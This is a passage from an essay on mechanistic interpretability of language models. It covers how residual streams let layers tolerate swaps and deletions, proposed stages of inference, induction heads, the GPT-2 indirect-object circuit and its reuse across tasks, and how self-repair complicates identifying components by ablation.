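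The idea that layers need to build on each other's results is roughly why Sun and colleagues tested the looped version, but its success has a simpler explanation. Averaging the outputs of ten layers shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth, and further passes make up for some of the loss. This would also explain why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

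Order mattered most for mathematics. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on the other benchmarks but steeply on GSM8K. In one problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, the altered model set up the right multiplications but got them wrong, giving 50.50 for 3 × 16.50 and 142 for 3 × 42. At least some of the calculation within a single pass seems to depend on layers running in sequence. Pythia was less tolerant of reordering than Llama2-7B.

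### How a layer can do without its neighbour

The residual stream explains much of this tolerance. Take layers 6 and 7 and write h for the stream that enters layer 6. In the intact network, the stream after layer 7 is:

h + F₆(h) + F₇(h + F₆(h))

With the two layers swapped, it is:

h + F₇(h) + F₆(h + F₇(h))

With layer 6 deleted, it is:

h + F₇(h)

By layer 6, h contains the embedding and the contributions of five layers, so one more contribution usually changes it only a little. F₇ therefore receives nearly the same input in all three cases and gives nearly the same output. Swapping the two layers keeps both of their contributions almost unchanged, while deleting a layer loses one. This fits the finding of Lad and colleagues that swaps do less harm. The argument fails if F₇ depends on the small piece that layer 6 added.

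In a network without a residual stream, layer 7 would receive only the output of layer 6. With both layers intact, the result would be F₇(F₆(h)), and deleting layer 6 would give layer 7 a kind of input it had never received in training. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work by Veit's group, which found that image networks tolerated the deletion of layers only if they had a residual stream.

Bypasses also let several layers share one function. Suppose layers 6 to 9 each raise the logit of the plural verb "are" by 1. Deleting any one of them would leave three quarters of the effect. Lad and colleagues found signs of such sharing when they used neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used a group of neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. In such cases the layer is the wrong unit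 for explaining the behaviour, and some circuit-tracing tools, called cross-layer transcoders, use units that write to several layers at once.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues concluded that language models go through four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in the second layer of a Pythia model specialises in joining the fragments of long words such as "refurbishments". In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features such as the meaning of a word in its context. Probes become more accurate in this stage, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.

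Prediction ensembling, the third stage, begins near the midpoint of the network. From there, neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens become more common, peaking at about 85 per cent of the depth. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them. Lad and colleagues tested this stage by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the later half of the network made the final prediction more definite than in the intact model, which is what we would expect if these layers sharpen an existing prediction.

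The evidence is strongest for the stages at the two ends of the network. Removing the first layer has a different effect from removing any other, and the late neurons act directly on the logits, so their effect is easy to calculate from the weights. The evidence for feature engineering comes largely from probes, which cannot show that the network uses the features they detect. Lad and colleagues describe the borders between stages as approximate. A layer can take part in several stages at once, and different tokens may go through the stages differently.

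### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

The ladder of abstraction requires more than a sequence of stages, because each layer would have to use the results of those below it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how far this happens, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer, s, and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer, l, changed:

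relative change = ‖Fₗ − F′ₗ‖ / ‖Fₗ‖

Fₗ is what layer l adds in the normal run, F′ₗ is what it adds when s is skipped, and the double bars denote a vector's length. A value of 0.2 means that skipping s changed layer l's contribution by a fifth of its length.

Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it but changed the model's output just as much. The late layers therefore seem to do important work largely independently of one another. They also barely affected the processing of later tokens, partly because of the architecture: what layer 60 computes for one token can affect later tokens only from layer 61 onwards, when few layers remain.

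Other measurements changed at about the same depth, near the middle of the network. The layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the stream, and the logit lens began to converge on the final answer. Most layers before that point tended to cancel part of what was already in the stream, while later layers mostly strengthened it. The drop in relative size alone would be weak evidence, since the stream grows as layers add to it and any fixed contribution becomes proportionally smaller. But steady growth would not produce a sudden drop in the middle.

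Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen models of different depth. They trained linear maps to predict the activations in each layer of the deeper model from those in each layer of the shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The deeper model seemed to spread the same process over more, smaller steps. If each layer were a discrete step in a fixed procedure, the twelfth layer of one model should instead match the twelfth layer of the other, and the deeper model should have extra steps at the end.

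Csordás and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and on questions that require several facts in a row. The models did not seem to use more of their depth on harder problems, and the researchers found no sign that they carried out the later steps of a solution in later layers.

Curth and colleagues disagree in part. They suspected that averaging over long answers and loosely graded difficulty might hide an effect, so they used family stories with chains of 2 to 10 relationships and one-word answers. In most of the smaller models they tested, the right answers appeared at the same depth for easy and hard stories. In several of the largest models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, the right answers appeared a few layers earlier for easy stories. Using activation patching, they also found that models generally began to combine information across the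 story in earlier layers when the chain was longer.

Training GPT-2 and Pythia models further on this task made the effect clearer, and it was strongest when the training did not preserve general language ability. So a transformer can learn to use its layers more like a sequence of dependent steps. Ordinary training seems to produce this only to a limited degree, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

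Two other studies from 2026 support the more sceptical view. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* compares the activations of successive layers with what different theories predict, and concludes that most layers of language models do not work by compositional assembly. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where a subset of layers makes most of the changes that matter for later use and the others mainly make small refinements. Which layers matter most depends on the kind of model.

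### Is abstract reasoning in the middle?

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that middle layers turn information about particular tokens into abstract rules, while outer layers mainly preserve and pass on information. They studied five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Their most direct evidence comes from sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern, ABBA, in different words. They trained a probe to recognise six such patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on another with no words in common. The probe worked best on what the middle layers added to the stream. At about the same depth, it became harder to tell which word the model had just received. This is good evidence that information about the pattern is available there in a form independent of the words, although patterns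 of repetition in four words are a very simple kind of abstraction.

They also ranked the attention heads in a Gemma model by how much each head combines information, and then removed heads in different orders. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they removed the highest-scoring heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. This shows that the ranking identifies heads that matter for mathematics problems. Showing that these heads matter for reasoning in particular would also require a task that needs little reasoning and on which the model still does well without them.

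The evidence that these heads are in the middle is weaker. The ranking comes from answers to ten questions, and it uses only the length of each head's output, so two heads that write completely different vectors of equal length score the same. The region also differs between models, lying towards the early layers in the smallest Qwen model and covering a wider range in the largest. Zhang and colleagues require only that it lie away from the outermost layers, a condition that many different arrangements would meet. Their results fit the finding of Sun and colleagues that performance on mathematics suffers most when middle layers run in the wrong order. Together, the two sets of results make it plausible that the middle layers contribute more than their share to reasoning, but they don't establish a reasoning stage with definite limits.

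### Soft stages and weak groups

The results of these experiments fit broad stages better than discrete steps. Early layers take in local context, middle layers develop features and late layers determine the output token, and this order recurs across several model families. But researchers disagree on the number of stages. Lad and colleagues count four, Sun and colleagues find three groups of layers with similar activations, and Csordás and colleagues see one main division near the middle. The family words become readable with the logit lens at two thirds of the depth, well after that division. The first layer has a special role, but the other borders between stages depend on the model and on what researchers measure.

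A stage could still be a level in another sense. Detokenization is a working part of predicting the next token, and the early heads that join word fragments are working parts of detokenization. Head, stage and whole network therefore form a short hierarchy, even though no layer is part of another. But to be a natural unit, a stage should also pass the test of near decomposability. The second half of Llama 3.1 70B fails this test and is closer to an aggregate, because its layers hardly affect one another and depend heavily on the first half.

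When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of another, they found strong direct links between particular layers. The links were sparse and did not always connect nearby layers. Groups based on strength of interaction would therefore have to combine parts from different depths instead of following the order of the layers.

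## Is a circuit a level between single components and the whole network?

The parts of a circuit can come from any layer. To find a circuit, researchers pick a single behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. The two best-known examples in language models are induction heads (2021) and the indirect-object circuit (2022). Barez and colleagues cite the work on both as extending the ideas of *Zoom In* from images to text.

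### Defining and scoring a circuit

We can draw a network's calculation as a graph M. Each node is something that a component computes, and an edge leads from one node to a later one that uses its output. In a transformer, nearly every component has an edge to every later one, because they all share the residual stream. A circuit C = (V, E) is a subgraph, with nodes V and edges E, that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers choose what the nodes are. Olah and colleagues used features, while *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used attention heads and treated the same head at two different tokens as two nodes.

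Anyone can pick out a subgraph, so the work lies in showing that it accounts for the behaviour. The usual test is to run the network with every node outside the circuit ablated. Write m(C) for the average logit difference in that run, m(M) for the intact network, m(∅) for the network with all nodes ablated, and m(M∖C) for the network with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues then define two scores:

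faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the logit difference is 4.5 for the intact network, 0.5 for the fully ablated network, 3.9 for the circuit alone, and 1.5 for the network without the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.9 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.85, and completeness is (1.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.25. The two scores add up to more than 1, which can happen when the circuit and the rest of the network partly duplicate each other.

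Both scores can be perfect even though the circuit lacks a part. Imagine a network in which head P must run and either head Q or head R can pass on its result. The logit difference is 4 if P and at least one of the other two run, and 0 otherwise. The circuit {P, Q} has a faithfulness of 1, and its completeness is 0 because nothing works without P. Yet R does the same job as Q. Wang and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which removes the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the whole network and compares the results:

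incompleteness(K) = |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

If K contains only Q, the circuit drops to 0 while the network stays at 4, and this gap shows that something is missing from the circuit. The test has to hold for every K, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only try a sample.

### How induction heads work

The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions the Dursleys again and again. GPT-style models split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last two of which are "urs" and "leys". A model that has read the name once can predict "leys" the next time it reaches "urs", in three steps:

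1. At the first "leys", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds information about "urs" to the stream at "leys". This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that came right after an "urs". It therefore attends to the first "leys".
3. The same later head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "leys".

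The later head is the induction head. Together, the two heads complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues found them in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs. Each head is a working part of the pattern completion, but the previous-token head is an earlier stage that supplies the induction head's input, not a part of the induction head itself.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than early ones because it has more text to go on, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. To identify induction heads, they gave the models random sequences of tokens, repeated once. A head counted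 as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raised that token's logit.

They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model's probability for the right token is roughly one and a half times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected, because they have no earlier head to add information about the previous token to a key.

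To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix in the previous token's key directly:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here j is the token's position, and training sets s to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

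For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, some from 15 snapshots of training. They also pointed out a rival explanation, that the jump might come when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then appear together with other mechanisms that contribute to the jump.

Later experiments have extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they could learn only from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. So induction heads are also necessary in larger models, at least for this kind of sequence. This task is much narrower than predicting ordinary text,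 so it remains open whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the heads form in a simplified transformer with a minimal task. They could describe the whole process with 3 of the many dimensions in which the parameters could have moved.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) also place circuits in a hierarchy, but theirs has three tiers of understanding: forming concepts, connecting them into facts, and replacing memorised facts with a compact rule. They link circuits to the third tier. Induction fits this tier because its rule works for any pair of tokens. The tiers are ordered by how general a model's understanding is, so they don't show what a circuit is part of or what its own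 parts are.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the school, John gave a ring to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their method, which they called path patching, replaces a head's output only where chosen later parts receive it and holds the other heads at their original values. This isolates a direct connection, whereas ordinary activation patching changes everything that comes after the head. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

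They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The table lists the classes in the order they process the example sentence. It includes three heads whose attention was less clear-cut than that of the others in their class.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Information about "John", to the token after it |
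| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | The position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | "Mary", to the logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the final "to" to the names | A lower logit for the name they attend to |
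| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Mostly "Mary", but mainly when the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. They choose "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") have reduced their attention to "John". Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the name to avoid and one about the position to avoid. They swapped in altered versions of each and found that a simple formula nearly fits the resulting logit difference:

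logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

The position signal p is 1 if intact and −1 if it indicates the wrong name's position. The name signal t is 1 if intact, 0 if it comes from a random name and −1 if it indicates the wrong name. When both signals are 1, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. When both are −1, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The position signal has more than twice as much effect as the name signal.

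### How well did the circuit pass its tests?

With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three unclear ones. It came closer to the intact network, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. The negative and supporting heads it lacks roughly cancel each other out in normal use, so a good faithfulness score alone does not prove that a circuit is complete.

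The full circuit did well on the stricter completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that produced a gap of 3.09 between circuit and network, out of a possible 3.56 or so. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Each of the 26 heads made a difference of at least 1 per cent in some setting, though several made little more than that.

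Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in only 0.4 per cent of cases. This is some evidence for the explanation, although they admitted that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

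All these scores were measured with the MLPs running as usual. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are the part of the mechanism that moves information between words, and some of the rest is still unexplained.

### Levels inside the circuit

The circuit gives a hierarchy with several steps:

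- Completing the sentence with "Mary"
  - Finding the repeated name
    - Duplicate-token heads match the second "John" with the first
    - The induction mechanism reaches the same place by a different route
      - Previous-token heads mark "went" as the word after "John"
      - Induction heads use the mark to locate the first "John"
  - Turning attention away from the repeated name (S-inhibition heads)
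  - Copying the remaining name (name movers)

Only some of these groups are mechanisms. The three name movers do similar jobs in parallel, so grouping them classifies them by role without describing how they work together. The previous-token and induction heads, by contrast, depend on each other, and neither type could find the first "John" this way alone. They form a small mechanism inside the larger one, which is the kind of intermediate level Craver's account describes.

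This small mechanism does a different job here than in the Harry Potter example, where an induction head copies the token that came after the earlier occurrence. Copying "went" would be useless for this task. The S-inhibition heads instead use the output of the induction heads as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce the pointer. We therefore can't infer a head's role from its type, and have to find out which larger mechanism it is part of.

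### The same heads in another task

Explaining how a model handles one type of sentence would be of limited use if the model had a separate circuit for every task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) therefore compared the indirect-object task with one about colours. The colour prompts describe three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task.

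They first found that the indirect-object circuit also exists in the larger model, GPT-2 Medium, but its negative name mover behaves differently. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, whereas the one in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. It was the most important head for the task.

The colour task turned out to use largely the same heads. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 per cent) were in both circuits. The other seven were three inhibition heads and one negative mover, which only the name task used effectively, and three "content gatherer" heads specific to the colour task, which collect information about the object in question. If we picked two groups of this size at random from the model's 384 heads, we would expect them to have about two heads in common. (This estimate is a little too low, because important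 heads tend to cluster in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads that sycophancy and lying have in common, corrects for this by also comparing heads within each layer.)

GPT-2 Medium found the right colour in only 49.6 per cent of cases. Its inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The intervention uses the correct answer, which makes this gain less impressive. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was almost bound to help, and doing this alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Redirecting only the inhibition heads gives better evidence, because accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent and the mover heads then paid less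 attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in a task where the model does not normally make good use of it.

Merullo and colleagues suspect a timing problem. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so information about the right object may be incomplete when the inhibition heads use it. If so, the order of the layers limits which parts a model can combine.

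The overlap was much lower with other tasks. Only 3 of the 18 components for choosing a later year in "from the year 1732 to the year 17" were also in the name circuit, as were 4 of the 16 for naming capital cities, all of them mover heads. The name and colour tasks also shared fewer heads in larger versions of GPT-2. Five of the ten most important heads were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were in GPT-2 XL, though several of GPT-2 XL's heads for the name task did similar work on the colour task. Larger models may use the same method for different tasks but with different heads.

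### Does overlap mean a shared method?

Newer studies have found reuse in other settings. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the heads that represent a given task were the same in two styles of prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to repeat material from their prompts. Searches on different kinds of facts found different sets of heads, but all the sets shared a component that carried over from one kind of fact to another. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani's group found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit also handles variants of the prompt, with some additional connections.

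Circuits may also combine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that Mondorf's group found overlapping circuits for similar edits to strings of text, and that these circuits could be combined to represent more complex edits.

Li and Subramani doubt that overlap between tasks' circuits shows a common method. Tasks may share a component because everything the model does depends on it. They studied six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples they took the top 10 per cent of heads and MLPs, then kept those that appeared in at least half the examples. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In one Llama model, 17 components were in all six circuits, and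 14 of them were whole MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but the neurons varied from one example to the next.

Their objection has less force against Merullo and colleagues, who compare only attention heads, find little overlap with unrelated tasks, and check what the shared heads do. The shared heads are therefore not just general-purpose components. But according to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, a head that takes part in two tasks may still produce different outputs in each.

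A more serious problem for all circuits of this kind is that the search method strongly affects the result. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Their two methods found circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, while one of the methods found circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. We should therefore want several methods to agree on a circuit before treating it as a fact about the network. Wang and colleagues have better grounds than most for their circuit, because they checked what each class of heads does instead of relying on a ranking. Even so, the boundary of their circuit depends on thresholds. For instance, they chose the eight backup heads using a cut-off they called arbitrary.

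### From a tree to a network of overlapping parts

In a tree of levels, each part belongs to one larger part, as each head of GPT-2 belongs to one attention block. Two groups in a tree can have members in common only if one group contains the other. Circuits break this rule, as these five heads from GPT-2 Medium illustrate. (The name 19.15 stands for head 15 in layer 19, counting from zero.)

| Head | Names | Colours | Capitals | Years |
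|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.15, mover | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9.9, induction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 14.14, mover | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12.3, inhibition | Yes | Active, but no help | No | No |
| 11.6, content gatherer | No | Yes | No | No |

The name and colour circuits share some heads, but each also has heads that the other lacks. The relations between parts and wholes form a network in which one head can belong to several circuits.

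Body parts can also serve several purposes. Throat muscles take part in both swallowing and breathing, and the pancreas contributes to both digestion and blood sugar control. Evolution usually adapts existing organs instead of building a new one for each purpose, and training likewise changes the parts a network already has. GPT-2 small also has only 144 heads to handle far more than 144 kinds of pattern, so some heads have to serve several purposes.

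Craver's levels apply only within one mechanism, so overlap between circuits is no objection to them. The name mover is at a lower level than the completion of the sentence, even if it also does other things. But because circuits overlap, we can't draw a single map with one place for each head, and we can't expect to change one behaviour by removing its circuit without affecting others.

### Applying the four tests

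The indirect-object circuit meets the condition of parthood. What a head computes at a given word is included in the calculation that produces "Mary".

Most of its heads also meet the condition of relevance. Changing the names changes the heads' outputs, and giving the heads these changed outputs alters the logits. The eight backup heads are doubtful cases because they contribute little while the name movers are intact. But the circuit omits the MLPs, and the model needs at least some of them.

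The circuit is clearly more than the sum of its parts. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the duplicate-token and induction heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. Path patching showed that the early heads act through the S-inhibition heads, so the two drops are largely the same effect measured at two points in a chain. Some effects within the chain do add up, such as those of the name and position signals.

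The case for calling the circuit a level is weakest on near decomposability. The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference when the other heads contribute only their averages, which suggests that it needs little specific information from them on these sentences. However, the worst cases in the completeness test show that heads outside the circuit can take over much of its work. The MLPs connect it to the rest of the network, and in GPT-2 Medium most of its heads also belong to the colour circuit. Nobody has shown that the 26 heads interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the network in general. The circuit is therefore a real mechanism for completing this type of sentence, with at least one further level inside it, but there is less support for treating it as a unit of GPT-2 small between the heads and the whole network.

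## Can a part be identified by removing it?

Much of the evidence for circuits depends on the inference that a component is part of the mechanism behind a behaviour if removing it changes that behaviour, and isn't if removing it changes nothing. Either conclusion can be wrong. A component that is part of the mechanism may seem useless because other components make up for its loss. Removing a component can also ruin a behaviour to which it contributes nothing specific, for instance when later components rely on a constant that it supplies.

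### When removal changes almost nothing

Wang and colleagues found the first problem in GPT-2 small. The three name movers copy "Mary" to the output, but removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. The researchers then searched for heads that affected the logits directly after the removal, and called the eight strongest the backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names about equally, one had favoured the first "John" and one had seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

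Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the attention or MLP output of one layer with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Dropout may still encourage compensation, but it isn't necessary.

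### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the change in the output when we remove its contribution and hold all other components at their original values. Its total effect is the change when later components can change in response. In an invented example, head A supports the right answer, a later MLP partly suppresses that answer, and a backup head contributes little at first.

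| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact network | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suppressing MLP | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The direct effect of removing head A is −2.0, but the total effect is only −0.6. The difference is self-repair:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

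The suppressing MLP accounts for 0.6 of this compensation and the backup head for 0.8. An ordinary ablation shows only the fall from 3.0 to 2.4, which would be the same if head A had contributed 0.6 and nothing had compensated.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At some depths, it was also quite predictable from the direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance.

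This regularity largely disappears with smaller parts and more varied text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens from its training data. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. We therefore can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

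Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still rank highest even when their measured effect is greatly reduced. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

Ranking parts by direct effect instead would favour the last stages of a computation over earlier parts that act through them. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, and the early layers of Chinchilla had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

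### Where the compensation comes from

Some of it requires no other component to change its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as much of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

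change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect of the removal is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a rescaling of 2 per cent offsets 38 per cent of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

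Suppression is a second source of compensation. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the most likely token, and lower it less when an attention layer that supports this token is removed. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP often made up for a tenth of a removed head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined.

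The backup heads need another explanation, because some of them take over the work of the removed heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components can improve the prediction in the stream in similar ways, so once an earlier one has done so, later ones have less to do. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, and that these heads began to do so on the indirect-object sentences when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. However, the model did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads, so this explanation cannot apply to all heads.

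### Was the compensation there before the removal?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation reveals a dependence that is always present, rather than triggering a reaction to damage as the term "self-repair" suggests. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the stated fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a series of values and measured how other units responded.

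They describe each value v as a "dose" λ. If a is the neuron's normal activation on a statement and m is the midpoint between that and its activation on the paired statement, then:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, can be a very different dose for different neurons. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint m is 4, and zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −4. This does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the neuron four times as far past the midpoint as the opposite statement would. If the activations are 1 and −1, the midpoint is 0, so zero ablation is a dose of 0 and removes only the difference.

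Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution E of most of the other units followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

If "own" is −0.4 and γ is −0.6, the unit contributes −1.0 in the intact model, −0.4 when the signal is removed and +0.2 when it is reversed. The unit appears to help after the removal, but it follows the same rule throughout. If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads that the method could test also followed a line of this kind, and all seven opposed the signal.

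This evidence covers one kind of question, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to read. It also doesn't rule out parts that seem inactive. A unit with an "own" value of 0.6 and a slope of −0.6 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.6 once the signal is gone, so it would look like a dormant backup while still fitting the line.

Corrections also occur without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The second layer also adjusted its correction when the researchers changed the strength of the first layer's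 contribution. Removing a layer in such a model also removes the next layer's correction of it, and an experimenter would record the loss of that correction as self-repair. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it does not explain the backup name movers.

### Finding a part that seems to do nothing

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as researchers measure each component separately in the intact network. The two can have the same activation, the same influence on the output for small changes and the same ablation effect of zero. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main parts first and look for components whose own removal now matters more than before:

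growth = effect of removing u after the main parts are gone − effect of removing u from the intact network

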